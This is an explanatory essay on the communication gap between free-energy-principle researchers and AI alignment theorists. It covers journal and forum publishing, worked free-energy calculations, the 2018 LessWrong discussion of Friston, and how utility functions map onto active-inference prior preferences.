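# Why free-energy-principle researchers and AI alignment theorists found each other hard to read

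## The two literatures and how each publishes

According to the free energy principle (FEP), every system that persists as a distinct thing, whether a cell, a brain or a person, can be described as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and a small group of collaborators have developed the idea since the mid-2000s, mostly in neuroscience and physics journals. Alignment theory is conceptual and mathematical research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Much of it appears as posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

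Both fields study what agents believe, what they aim at, and how the two combine into action. Yet members of each have reported that they could not follow the other field's work, or could follow it but had no way to check it. A reader who makes this complaint may not know the symbols, or may have understood the text and thought it wrong.

### What each side studies

Active inference is the theory of how agents perceive and act by minimising free energy, with their goals written as probability distributions. It is narrower and riskier than the FEP, which covers anything that holds together over time, so someone could accept the FEP as mathematics and still reject active inference as an account of the brain. In *Free energy*, an introduction for philosophers, Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2022) call the principle the "most famous tenet" of active inference, which makes it part of the theory, whereas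 others treat it as the theory's foundation. A reader who has learned one usage and then meets the other can easily misjudge how broadly a criticism applies.

Papers under review at the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue, give a fair sample of what alignment theorists ask about agents. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* models an agent whose training guarantees only that its values satisfy some proxy for human values, and identifies conditions under which such an agent would drive human value below a catastrophic level if it optimised hard. *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents* gives the exact condition under which a panel of AI reviewers voting on another AI's proposed actions is safe even though its members may be misaligned. *General Agents Contain World Models* extends an earlier theorem to agents that randomise and see only part of their environment. The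 earlier theorem showed that if a deterministic agent that can see its whole environment is general enough and close enough to optimal, an outsider can approximately reconstruct the environment just by querying the agent.

That last result is close to Friston's subject, but the argument runs in the opposite direction. The theorem starts from what an agent can do and derives that it must have a model of its world, whereas an FEP theorist starts from a system that persists and describes it as if it had one. Mann and colleagues note that some active inference scholars use such models only to describe an agent's dynamics, without claiming that the agent has one inside it. So two researchers could agree that "agents have world models" and mean quite different things.

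### Variational free energy, worked through

A generative model is a joint probability distribution p(o,s) over observations o and the hidden states s that cause them. Mann and colleagues illustrate it with a cat that is always in the kitchen or the bedroom and always either meowing or purring. The whole model is the share of time the cat spends in each combination: 40% meowing in the kitchen, 20% purring in the kitchen, 10% meowing in the bedroom and 30% purring in the bedroom.

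Now someone in the living room hears a meow. In this literature, surprise means the negative log probability of an observation under a model, −ln p(o), not a feeling. Meows have a total probability of 0.5, so the surprise of this one is ln 2, or about 0.693. Bayes' theorem directly gives an 80% chance that the cat is in the kitchen (0.4 divided by 0.5).

The trouble is in the 0.5. To get p(o) one has to add up p(o,s) over every possible hidden state. With two rooms that is nothing. With continuous states the sum becomes an integral, and often nobody can compute it. Variational free energy gets round the problem by scoring any candidate belief q(s) with quantities already to hand:

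F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

Here E_q means the average over hidden states, weighted by q. The formula needs the belief, the observation and the generative model, and p(o) appears nowhere in it. The connection with surprise takes two lines, since p(o,s) equals p(s|o) times p(o):

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o) ≥ −ln p(o)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. F is therefore an upper bound on surprise, and it touches the bound when q is the correct Bayesian answer. An agent that adjusts q to push F down moves towards that answer without ever computing p(o). With the cat's percentages, and a meow, the numbers come out like this:

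| Belief that the cat is in the kitchen | KL from the Bayesian answer | F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 (the belief before any sound) | 0.105 | 0.798 |
| 0.8 (the Bayesian answer) | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 (certainty) | 0.223 | 0.916 |

Machine learning researchers also use variational free energy (F), but with the sign flipped. They call it the evidence lower bound (ELBO) and maximise it, where Friston minimises F. Active inference papers often split F into "complexity" minus "accuracy". Mann and colleagues describe the same two terms as a penalty for overfitting plus a penalty for failing to explain the data, and they write w and x where other papers have s and o. An alignment researcher with a machine learning background probably knows the mathematics already but could still fail to recognise it in an active inference paper.

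The two lines above show that F bounds surprise for any q and any p. They do not show that a cell or a person minimises F, or that everything that persists can be described as minimising it. The FEP needs a further argument for those claims, and its proponents have revised that argument more than once. Active inference also has to cover how agents choose what to do, so it scores plans by expected free energy, a related quantity in which a probability distribution also specifies the goal.

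### How a claim travels in a journal

Journals do most of their checking before publication. An editor decides whether to send a submitted manuscript for review, and a few specialists, usually anonymous, write reports. The author revises the manuscript, and the editor accepts or rejects it. *Biology & Philosophy* received the article by Mann and colleagues on 9 June 2022 and accepted it on 30 June, which is quick for a journal. The article introduces a themed collection, which may explain the speed.

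After publication, the text doesn't change, so anyone who cites a 2022 paper in 2026 is citing the words the editor accepted. A critic who thinks the paper is wrong writes another one, which goes through the same process, and readers discover the dispute by following citations. This system helps researchers build on a result, but it is a poor way to find out whether anyone understood it. A reviewer's trouble following an equation, for example, normally stays in the editor's files.

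The founders of the Alignment Journal argue that peer review wastes effort because it takes a great deal of experts' time, and a confidential process then reduces their work to one bit, accept or reject. They also call traditional journals slow, expensive, conservative and often unfamiliar with alignment research. They were making the case for a rival journal, so I discount their criticism somewhat, but the point about the single bit seems right to me, and familiar to anyone who has tried to learn a field from its published papers alone.

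Put plainly, a bare acceptance tells an outsider nothing about which steps the reviewers found hard or doubtful.

### How a claim travels on the forums

LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Authors there publish first, and readers judge the posts afterwards by voting them up or down. A vote counts for more if the voter's own contributions have earned more points, called karma. The site asks people to vote up what they want to see more of, so a post can score well even if no voter has checked its derivations. Any checking happens in the comments, often within hours, and the author can reply there or edit the post.

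The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a more selective site for researchers. Its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, whose text dates from 2021, argues that immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality" suit a young field better than journals or conferences. The team suggests posting the kind of thought a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab. It also says it holds content to a higher standard than on LessWrong and heavily vets both submissions and members. At the time, about 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's work from LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally did not guarantee membership. Everyone else could post on LessWrong and hope for promotion, or submit directly and wait a few days for a decision. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* complains of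 a refusal after a "long and opaque process".

In the comments under that FAQ, a reader who came to the field in late 2021 described taking its reading list literally and starting with *Embedded Agency*, a series on agents that are part of the world they reason about. The reader found it a confusing introduction and suggested changes. Another commenter later said the list had become even more outdated. The list was still there, but anyone can see both objections beside the text, which a journal page would not offer.

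Outsiders can correct a forum post more easily than a journal article. A neuroscientist who spots an error about the FEP in an Alignment Forum post can point it out under the LessWrong copy the same day, though they get little professional credit for it because universities regard this kind of review as informal. To correct a journal article, an alignment researcher has to write a paper, or else a post that Friston's colleagues may never see.

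### Reviewed alignment theory in late 2026

Alignment researchers have tried to build something in between. Gietelink Oldenziel's *Proceedings of ILIAD* describes the conference journal of ILIAD, a series of meetings on mathematical approaches to alignment. The organisers were satisfied with the first issue, though they found the work onerous and had more trouble keeping a consistent standard than they had expected. They said in reply to a question under the post that they would love a paper comparing definitions of "agent" in the academic literature and on the Alignment Forum. For the second issue, tied to a conference in August 2025, they offered reviewers $200 for a useful report and $400 for an excellent one.

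The Alignment Journal grew out of that experiment. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October 2026 that the journal was open for submissions. It pays reviewers and publishes a review summary with every paper, in which a reviewer sets out the paper's strengths, its caveats and who should read it. That summary may matter more than the acceptance for legibility, meaning how little work a competent outsider needs to find out what a text claims and to check it. The journal's home page shows four papers under review and none published, so it is too early to tell.

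The Alignment Journal might publish FEP research, depending on how the author frames it. The journal welcomes work on agent foundations, information theory and statistical physics, but for now is unlikely to review cognitive science. A paper on the stochastic dynamics of agents might be accepted if it advanced the understanding of AI, but the same mathematics presented as a theory of the cortex probably would not be.

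### Four barriers and a test

Philosophers of biology share journals with Friston, and they also struggled to understand his framework. Mann and colleagues, who were not writing about alignment researchers, call it "notoriously difficult to understand" and blame unfamiliar mathematics, rapid development by a small group, and an unclear relation between its mathematical and empirical claims. Publishing in different venues therefore cannot fully explain why the two fields found each other hard to read, though it may well contribute.

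Notation and vocabulary are the most obvious barrier. "Surprise" and "model" are ordinary words with technical meanings, and variational free energy (F) is the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO). A patient reader with a glossary can get past this.

A glossary doesn't help when the formalism is unsettled. If a definition changes between papers, a reader who has checked one version must check the next, and a critic may refute a version its proponents no longer hold. The ILIAD organisers' wish for a comparison of definitions suggests that alignment theory has the same problem.

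Venue here means where a text appears, who comes across it and how they can answer. Differences in venue can keep two people from reading or answering each other even when both write clearly.

A community's standard of argument is what it accepts as establishing a claim. The Alignment Journal looks for claims that would still matter without any particular model or dataset, and it will accept "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". A neuroscientist may want a simulation or a model fitted to brain recordings. In *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, the site's lead administrator tells newcomers that the team aims for a culture uncommon among web forums, so outsiders have conventions to learn there too.

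One way to separate these barriers from plain disagreement is to ask whether the difficulty would remain if the two sides agreed on every claim. A researcher who accepts that F bounds surprise may still be unable to find that statement in an active inference paper, which is a problem of legibility. But if a critic understands the FEP perfectly well and thinks it doesn't predict what any particular system will do next, the disagreement is on substance, even if the critic phrases it as "I can't see what this means", because the complaint would vanish if the critic came to agree.

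The test works least well on standards of argument. Two people can agree on a conclusion while one of them still cannot see why the other's argument supports it. Under the test, this is a legibility problem, but if "every claim" includes claims about what counts as good evidence, it is a disagreement. An unsettled formalism causes a different difficulty, because nobody can agree or disagree with a claim until someone has specified what the claim is.

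## The 2018 attempt to read Friston on Slate Star Codex and LessWrong

In early March 2018, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander posted *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, and on LessWrong. He was interested in Friston's explanation of depression, but couldn't follow it without the theory behind it. He said he had no deep understanding of the subject, and pieced his version together from an interview with Friston, other people's explanatory posts and conversations with neuroscientists who claimed to understand part of it.

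### Four meanings of one term

Alexander thought part of the trouble was that people use "free energy" in four ways. The first is the quantity in variational Bayesian methods, along with the claim that the brain runs such a method. In the second, minimising free energy means getting close to the Bayesian answer by any method. The third is the psychological claim that reducing uncertainty is the only basic drive. The fourth concerns staying alive. A body could in principle have any combination of temperature and heart rate, but a living one keeps itself near 98°F and 70 beats a minute, and a theorist can describe that as turning a spread-out probability distribution into a narrow one.

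Alexander got through the first two. The third made little sense to him, because people care a great deal about what a relationship with a particular attractive person would be like and hardly at all about what the middle letter of the Bible is, though they are uncertain about both. He could state the fourth but could not connect it to the others. Friston had told the interviewer that the idea first came to him at eight, when he noticed that woodlice move faster in the sun and slower in the shade. Alexander asked how this observation related to the rest.

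More precise terms would have cleared up some of Scott Alexander's confusion. The drive to reduce uncertainty comes from expected free energy, not from the variational free energy in the Bayesian equations, and the fourth meaning he gives "free energy" is the free-energy principle (FEP) itself. But Friston didn't keep the terms distinct either. In the interview, he calls the FEP an unfalsifiable principle, but also says he and his colleagues now call it "active inference", a term other writers reserve for the narrower theory.

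Alexander wrote that he would normally give up at this point. He kept going, and did not treat his confusion as evidence against the theory, because of Friston's record. He described Friston as the most-cited living neuroscientist and the inventor of large parts of modern brain imaging. He ended by asking for help and tentatively summarising the theory as the claim that living things perceive, think, act and keep their bodies stable all by minimising free energy. He could not tell whether this was useful or only a nice way of looking at things.

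He also asked people who work on machine ethics whether the FEP, if it were right, would disprove the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong replied that it would not. Free energy accounts equally well for a person throwing a punch and for the same person holding back, so predicting which will happen requires adding motives, much as a weather forecaster adds wind speed and pressure. Armstrong could answer the question that mattered most to alignment readers without settling which of the four meanings Friston had in mind.

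### Earlier readers who got stuck

Alexander opened his post with a quotation from the journal *Neuropsychoanalysis*, written by the leader of a journal club at Columbia University's psychiatry department. The club's 15 PET and fMRI researchers, who held well over $10 million in federal research grants between them, spent an hour and a half on Friston's *The free-energy principle* (2010), a review article in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*. They failed to understand it, although the room included three statisticians, two physicists, a physical chemist and a nuclear physicist. The leader then took the paper to a physicist at Princeton, a neurophysiologist at Stanford and a neurobiologist at Cold Spring Harbor, and none of them understood it either.

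Alexander names the journal but not the author. The passage very probably comes from Freed (2010), a four-page review in that journal. It covers five papers, including the one the club had read.

Neither the venue nor a lack of mathematical training explains the result very well. The readers were brain imagers reading an article in a neuroscience journal, Friston had helped invent their field's methods, and between them they knew enough mathematics to follow a bound on a logarithm. This is an anecdote, though, and ninety minutes isn't long for a twelve-page article that proposes a unified theory of the brain.

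The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also found Friston hard to read, as he says in his 2013 blog post *The lure of free energy*, but he had no trouble with the inference part. He explains in his own words that free energy equals a KL divergence plus surprise, then separates two claims about perception. The first is that the brain runs the variational algorithm, which could be false, since it might use random sampling instead. The second is only that the brain somehow approximates the Bayesian answer, which would keep free energy low whatever method it used. Alexander's first two meanings follow the same split.

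Schwarz had trouble with the theory's account of action. On a simple reading, a person reaches for a slice of pizza because their brain gives a high probability to their already having one, and grabbing the slice makes the belief come true. He called this "clearly nuts", because a person has to know that the pizza is still on the plate to pick it up. Something must also produce these convenient hallucinations, or it would be a miracle that they were mostly about pleasant things. So he tried a second reading, with one probability distribution for the present and another for the goal. He found this much more plausible and much less revolutionary, because perception and action then minimise different quantities and only the mathematics is similar.

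To recover the grand theory, Schwarz had to guess where the goal distribution comes from. He guessed that it records how often creatures of a given type are in each state. Body temperature fits this guess, since animals are usually at the temperature they try to maintain. Other cases don't fit. Many insects have thousands of offspring, nearly all of which die very young, but insects don't try to die young. Animals also seek out mating even when it is extremely rare.

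The insects refute the theory as Schwarz wrote it down. Whether they also refute Friston's depends on whether Schwarz guessed the right distribution, and he offers his reconstruction only "as far as I can tell". A defender could reply that the goal distribution comes from natural selection and covers the states an organism needs, however uncommon they are. That reply might be good, but critics who have to supply a missing definition before objecting can always be told that they supplied the wrong one.

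### jamii and the multi-armed bandit

The two highest-scoring comments on the LessWrong copy of Alexander's post are a complaint from the user jamii and a reply to it. The year before, jamii had heard Friston give a guest lecture, cornered him afterwards, and then spent several days working through the papers with the multi-armed bandit problem in mind.

In that problem a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each pull may win money and also reveals something about the machine, so the gambler must repeatedly choose between the machine that looks best so far and one that might be better. This is about the simplest problem in which winning and learning conflict. Active inference theorists say that a single score can resolve the conflict. Readers can therefore test whether they understand the theory well enough to use it by trying to write down the generative model,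 the goal and the score for two slot machines. If they can't, they at least learn which part they are missing.

jamii did not get that far. Few of the papers contained concrete examples, and those that did often skipped important steps in the mathematics or used notation that was ambiguous or inconsistent. jamii could find no released code for Friston's game-playing examples. The papers did not even all implement the same model. The closest thing to a worked case was an article called *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, which jamii thought had most of a model in it. The Wikipedia page explained little, but its notation was at least consistent.

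Qiaochu Yuan, another commenter, gave up on Friston's depression paper for similar reasons and gave a small example. The paper repeatedly treats the mean and the precision (the inverse of the variance) as sufficient statistics, meaning that these two numbers capture all the information in the data about the distribution. Yuan pointed out that this is true of Gaussian distributions but not in general. Friston's models often assume Gaussian beliefs, so the statement may well be correct there, but someone who hasn't picked up the assumption from earlier papers will think it is a mistake.

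These problems would make Friston hard to read even for someone who accepted all his claims. jamii also had complaints about the theory's results, which could apply however well it was written. Nobody seemed to have used the theory to solve a new problem, or even a trivial old one, and jamii could find no good comparison with existing models that would show, for instance, which trade-offs between exploring and exploiting the theory allows.

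jamii was "leaning towards" the view that the emperor had no clothes, partly because so many people claimed to understand the theory and none of them had produced an accessible example. This inference has some force. It would have more if universities rewarded people for writing worked examples. jamii was unwilling to spend any more time on the subject, but offered to return if somebody produced a Python notebook, a document that mixes explanation with code the reader can run, solving a standard problem such as the bandit. That was a sensible thing to ask for, because a program with an undefined symbol in it won't run. Active inference researchers did publish code and tutorials for outsiders in later years, but nobody in the 2018 thread produced the notebook.

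Eli Sennesh, who wrote the reply, was a doctoral student in a lab with ties to Friston's branch of neuroscience. He agreed at once that the papers contained different models and explained why he thought so. jamii found the comment more informative than most of the papers and asked whether Sennesh had learned this from them or from a better source. Sennesh had no better source. Although the theory's central inequality takes only two lines to derive, he had spent two years going back and forth between Friston's papers, other people's papers on free energy and the ordinary literature on variational inference. Before that, he had spent three years reading computational cognitive science.

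In the same comment, Sennesh said he had presented free-energy material "last March", probably March 2017, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that does mathematical research on alignment. He wrote that everyone there was "exactly as confused" as Alexander. This is one participant's recollection, and he doesn't say what he presented or what the audience asked. If it is accurate, MIRI's researchers were confused even though they, unlike jamii, could interrupt the speaker and ask him to define a symbol. But Sennesh was only about a year into his two years of reading, so the talk may have been harder to follow than one he could have given later.

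### The dark room

Alexander and Schwarz both raise an objection that was already old by 2018. If living things act to minimise surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen to them.

jamii had found an answer in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, which concedes that in one sense the objection is right and describes going to bed. The paper adds that nobody can keep it up, because sooner or later a person in a dark room becomes dehydrated or short of blood sugar, and those are surprising states. Alexander was unmoved. He could easily imagine a world where everybody longed to stay in bed and grudgingly got up to keep themselves alive, and it did not look much like ours.

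jamii then suggested that something had gone wrong in the move from mathematics to prose. People were arguing about the phrase "minimise prediction error", whereas the models minimise free energy. A dark room obviously does well by the phrase. jamii didn't know how to calculate how well it does by the equation.

Sennesh said this was where the trouble lay. When Friston writes "surprise" he means −log p(s|m), the improbability of a sensation s under the organism's generative model m. Readers hear −log p(s), the improbability of the sensation given how often it actually turns up, and Sennesh warned that with this second reading "the whole thing" falls apart. (His s stands for what the organism senses. Many active inference papers use the same letter for hidden states, which doesn't help.)

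Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal can be fed or hungry and in the light or in the dark, and that its model gives these four sensations the following probabilities:

| What the animal senses | Probability under its model | Surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fed, in the light | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Fed, in the dark | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Hungry, in the light | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| Hungry, in the dark | 0.02 | 3.91 |

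After the animal eats and walks into a dark room, its surprise is 1.20, already higher than it would be outside. By the next day it is hungry and its surprise has risen to 3.91, the highest value in the table. An observer could instead ignore the animal's model and log what it senses. After a week nearly every entry would be "hungry, in the dark", so that sensation's frequency would be close to 1 and its surprise, calculated from the log, would be close to 0. By this measure the dark room is a perfect place for the animal to live. The dark room objection calculates surprise from the log, but Friston's theory calculates it from the animal's model, as in the table.

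Friston's 2010 paper, the one the Columbia researchers read, already contained the correct definition. Its glossary defines free energy as a bound on the surprise of some data "given a generative model". The simple version of the objection fails once that phrase is included, but the phrase is very easy to lose when somebody summarises the theory as "organisms minimise surprise".

But the animal leaves the room only because its model keeps giving hunger a low probability. If it updated the table by Bayes' rule after a week of being hungry in the dark, that state would become the least surprising of the four and the animal would stay put. Some of its expectations must therefore hold despite the evidence. Sennesh accepts this. He says evolution builds in expectations about the internal organs that the brain can revise only a little, so a creature in a dark room gets few surprising signals from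 its eyes and ears but increasingly surprising ones from its gut. That may be good biology, but an expectation that drives behaviour and barely changes with evidence functions as a goal, and Schwarz had asked five years earlier where the goals came from.

The simulation jamii studied raises the same question. A small car sits in a valley and must reach a point up the slope. It does not stay at the bottom, which suggested to jamii that the equation differs from the slogan. Sennesh thought Friston was "downright cheating". Friston first puts the car in an environment that teaches it where to go, with only perceptual learning switched on. He then turns the learning off, so the car can reduce free energy only by acting. It climbs because it has learned to expect to climb and can no longer revise that expectation. This shows that an agent can minimise free energy without sitting still, but Friston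 put the destination into the training.

In the interview that Alexander quotes, Friston gives another answer, that the first thing anyone does in a dark room is turn on the light, because that resolves uncertainty. This appeals to expected free energy, a different quantity. Sennesh's second proposal was that a brain that models the distant causes of its sensations has to leave the room, since the walls cut it off from those causes and somebody might knock at any moment. Charlie Steiner, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, objected that Sennesh had switched from errors in predicting sense data to expected errors across everything the model covers. Sennesh more or less agreed, and said he had only wanted to show how radically the meaning of minimising prediction error changes with the modeller's assumptions.

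Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, distinguished two quite different algorithms that both fit the phrase. By then the thread contained several explanations of why people leave dark rooms, and not all of them were in terms of the same quantity.

### A language for models

Sennesh's general defence was that jamii had been looking for the wrong sort of thing. Friston trained as a physicist and wants the FEP to resemble a physical law more than a computer program. Sennesh compared the FEP to a "domain-specific language", a programming language designed for one kind of task. Similarly, the term "supervised learning" covers many neural networks without specifying how to build any particular one. Learning the grammar of C, he wrote, doesn't teach someone how the game *Half-Life 2* works.

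Sennesh used Schwarz's pizza example to show how to write a model in this language. In ordinary variational inference, a belief Q shifts to fit a generative model P. The modeller adds the body's position, as sensed by the muscles and joints, to P, and puts a motor command in Q where an estimate of that position would normally go. Ordinary inference can only move the estimate towards the facts, but here the muscles carry out the command, so the facts can also move towards the estimate. Finally, the modeller fixes the goal in P at "eating pizza". As the program keeps lowering free energy, the command and the body adjust to each other until the hand reaches the plate and Sennesh eats the pizza.

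He warned that he was simplifying. He thought "pure" active inference, as he called it, was too complicated and too badly written up to give anyone a useful intuition. He also thought that Friston's papers treated models with very different empirical content as the same because they all used variational inference. He was making the same complaint as jamii, even though he thought the work was worth defending.

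Even in Sennesh's simplified version, one formula puzzled a later commenter, who asked why the other senses depended only on the position of the body and not also on what was out in the world. The question seems fair, because the formula as written implies that once a person's posture is known, the presence of a pizza makes no difference to what they see. Sennesh may have had some further assumption in mind, but the thread contains no reply. The matter is trivial in an informal comment, but it is the kind of skipped step that had held jamii up for several days in the papers.

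For anyone determined to read those papers, Sennesh listed what he looked for. He asked what the generative model was, which variables it treated as observable, and what the method of inference was. Above all, he wanted to know which predictions the agent updates when they fail and which it makes true by acting. The dark room problem depends entirely on that distinction, and a reader who can make it for a given paper knows where the author has put the goals.

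The defence explains why the models differed from paper to paper. It also makes the notebook jamii wanted less useful, since a program that plays slot machines, well or badly, would test one model and not the language. But a language can't be true or false about brains, only convenient or clumsy to use. Sennesh seemed content with that. He thought a specialist in probability would pick up the mathematics quickly, but he called the theory "a hot mess" as computer science and psychology, though not bullshit.

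Steiner thought a short 2009 article by Friston clearly proposed a model of human perception and action that could be wrong. According to that model, learning reduces one particular KL divergence, between the brain's changeable model of the causes of its sensations and the causes it infers from the senses. Steiner wanted to know why anyone should expect brains to do that. He followed the article's reference to Friston's 2010 paper, skimmed it for a derivation or motivation of the equations, and found "exactly nothing". A closer reading might have turned something up. But Steiner could already state the claim, so neither a glossary nor running code would have given him the reason to believe it that he was missing. Sennesh replied that he did not take Friston at "110% of his word". He read Friston as he read any other cognitive modeller, and judged the techniques by how well they worked on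 new experiments and known data.

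## One claim about preferences in two notations

In 2018 Alexander was confused by something more basic than Schwarz's question about where the goals come from. He wrote on Tumblr that he didn't see how a probability distribution could equal a utility function. His example was an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips. If a world with lots of paperclips gets 100% and a world with none gets 0%, what probability should a world with 5 paperclips get, or 10, or 200?

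Christiano copied the question into the comments under Alexander's post. He said he knew nothing about the wider discussion but that this part was easy.

### A goal as a number and as a probability

An alignment theorist usually writes a goal as a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome w a number. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of U over the action's possible outcomes. Doubling every number or adding 7 to each doesn't change the agent's choices, so in expected utility theory the old and new numbers represent the same preferences.

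Active inference theorists call their goal distribution, P, the prior preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes it as a distribution that "indicates what states or observations are more likely for the agent". A newcomer would probably take that for a forecast.

Christiano translated one into the other like this:

P(w) = exp(U(w)) / Z

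Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If each paperclip adds 0.095 to U, one more paperclip makes a world 10% more likely. If each adds 0.693, one more makes a world twice as likely. Christiano described this as the difference between kind of wanting paperclips and really wanting them. Alexander's question can be answered once we know how much the agent wants each paperclip. If each one makes a world 10% more likely, a world with 10 paperclips is about 1.6 times as likely as a world with 5.

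Taking logarithms gives ln P(w) = U(w) − ln Z. Since ln Z is the same for every outcome, an action that raises the expected value of U raises the expected value of ln P by the same amount. An agent that maximises expected log probability therefore chooses the same actions as one that maximises expected utility.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thanked Christiano for his comments: "Finally I understand what this 'active inference' stuff is about". She then asked whether there had been any significant theoretical results since a 2012 paper by Rawlik and colleagues. Sennesh recognised it as the original paper on KL control and saved the reference. In KL control, an agent acts to bring the distribution of outcomes close to a target distribution. Kosoy already knew the relevant mathematics but had not recognised it under the name "active inference".

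Her case is therefore a fairly clear example of a legibility problem, though the version she understood was Christiano's, and he had not worked it out from Friston's papers.

### What expected free energy adds

An active inference agent doesn't score its plans by expected log probability alone. It uses expected free energy, which *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) writes in essentially this form:

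G(π) = KL[q(o|π) ‖ P(o)] + E_q(s|π)[H[p(o|s)]]

Here π is a plan and q(o|π) is the distribution of outcomes the agent predicts if it follows that plan. The KL term, called risk, measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. H is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution. It is 0 when the result is certain and 0.693 for a fair coin. The second term, called ambiguity, is the entropy that would remain in the observations even if the agent knew the hidden state. Lower values of both terms are better.

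Suppose the listener in the first section's cat example can lure the cat into either the kitchen or the bedroom, and wants to hear purring 90% of the time. In the kitchen the cat meows two-thirds of the time, which gives a risk of 0.934 and an ambiguity of 0.637. In the bedroom it meows a quarter of the time, which gives a risk of 0.092 and an ambiguity of 0.562. The bedroom has the lower total, 0.655 compared with 1.570, so the listener lures the cat there. Most of the difference comes from the preference for purring, and a little comes from the cat being more predictable in the bedroom.

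The same total also splits another way:

G(π) = −E_q[ln P(o)] − information gain

Information gain is how much the agent expects its observations to tell it about the hidden states. The goal term is now Christiano's expected log probability with the sign flipped. Active inference researchers usually call it extrinsic or pragmatic value, according to *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025). *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) calls the information term epistemic value, and also points out that risk plus ambiguity is KL control with ambiguity added, the connection Kosoy had made.

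Risk and extrinsic value are different quantities, although both sound like names for how well the plan serves the goal. Unlike extrinsic value, risk also depends on the entropy of the predicted outcomes. Someone who reads about risk in one paper and extrinsic value in the next could easily miss the difference, because the terms in each paper add up to the same total.

The name "expected free energy" can also mislead, because it suggests the average of the variational free energy that an agent will have in the future. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) compares the two term by term, matching complexity with risk and accuracy with ambiguity. It warns that they are similar in form but fundamentally different kinds of function, since one scores beliefs and the other scores plans. Researchers have also used competing definitions of expected free energy, some of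 which put the preferences over hidden states and others over observations.

### Two actions and four scores

The LessWrong user vV_Vv raised two objections to Christiano's translation. One was that multiplying U by a positive number changes P, although in utility theory it doesn't change the preferences. The other was that maximising expected log probability can lead to a different action from maximising expected utility.

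To show this, vV_Vv imagined a world with two states and an agent with two actions. Action A leads to state 0 with probability 0.99, and action B leads there with probability 0.5. State 0 has utility 0.001 and state 1 has utility 0, so A has the higher expected utility. Yet vV_Vv calculated an expected log probability of −2.31 for A and −0.69 for B, which makes B the better action by that measure.

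The calculation is right, but it is for a different quantity. In Christiano's phrase "expected log probability under this distribution", the last three words are ambiguous. He meant the average of ln P over the outcomes the action produces, whereas vV_Vv averaged the log probability that the action gives each outcome, weighting the outcomes by P. vV_Vv knew that averaging the other way round favours A and objected that inference doesn't normally work that way. The objection holds for fitting a model to data by maximum likelihood, but variational inference averages over q, as in the formula for F in the first section.

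A constructed example with larger utilities makes the sizes easier to see. Let U be 1 in state 0 and 0 in state 1, so that P is 0.731 for state 0 and 0.269 for state 1. The two actions stay the same. The agent always sees which state it ends up in, so ambiguity is zero and expected free energy equals KL(q‖P).

| Score | Action A | Action B | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility (higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.50 | A |
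| Expected log P, averaged over q (higher is better) | −0.323 | −0.813 | A |
| KL(q‖P) (lower is better) | 0.267 | 0.120 | B |
| Reversed cross-entropy, −ln q averaged over P (lower is better) | 1.246 | 0.693 | B |

Expected log P agrees with expected utility, as Christiano said it would. But B does better on the score that active inference uses here, KL(q‖P), where lower is better. This score is the negative of expected log P, minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. It comes to 0.323 − 0.056 = 0.267 for A and 0.813 − 0.693 = 0.120 for B. B wins because its outcome is more uncertain. P gives state 0 a probability of 73%, and by this measure 50% is closer to 73% than 99% is.

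Because ambiguity is zero, the subtracted entropy is also the information gain. The agent observes its resulting state, so it learns the outcome of a coin toss by choosing B. An active inference theorist could describe that as curiosity. An alignment theorist might reply that there was nothing to be curious about until the agent chose to toss the coin. Both could accept every number in the table, since they would be disagreeing about what an agent should value.

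Another commenter, Bird Concept, had put much the same worry to Sennesh in terms of fruit. Someone who values apples at 3 and oranges at 1 wants only apples, because apples are better, not a mixture that is 75% apples. Sennesh asked why such a person would spend money on oranges. This doesn't really answer the question, since a person can buy an orange when the shop has no apples and still take an apple whenever both are available. Whether the agent mixes depends on the score being optimised. With Christiano's formula, P gives apples 88%. An agent free to choose any odds would give apples 88% to minimise KL(q‖P), but 100% to maximise expected log P.

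### Where the temperature goes

The strength of the agent's preferences needs its own symbol. P(w) is then proportional to exp(βU(w)), where β is the inverse temperature, a term from physics. A high β concentrates P on the best outcomes, and a low β spreads it out.

In the example, A has the lower KL(q‖P) once β exceeds about 1.30. With β at 2, P becomes 0.881 and 0.119, and the scores are 0.091 for A and 0.434 for B. The reversed cross-entropy favours A only above about 1.75, so between those two values the choice of action depends on the order of the distributions. Expected log P favours A for every positive β. Someone trained in utility theory would expect multiplying U by 2 to leave the agent's choice unchanged, but here it reverses that choice.

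Christiano accepted that behaviour depends on "preferences + temperature", and said this was what he had meant about wanting something a little or a lot. He also conceded that his formulation favours actions that generate a lot of entropy. The KL score does favour them, but his original sentence about expected log probability didn't. He then suggested a less elegant formula in which action sequences with higher expected utility are more probable. In the example, the agent would choose A about 62% of the time. Raising β would make it choose A more reliably, and no value of β would make B the better action.

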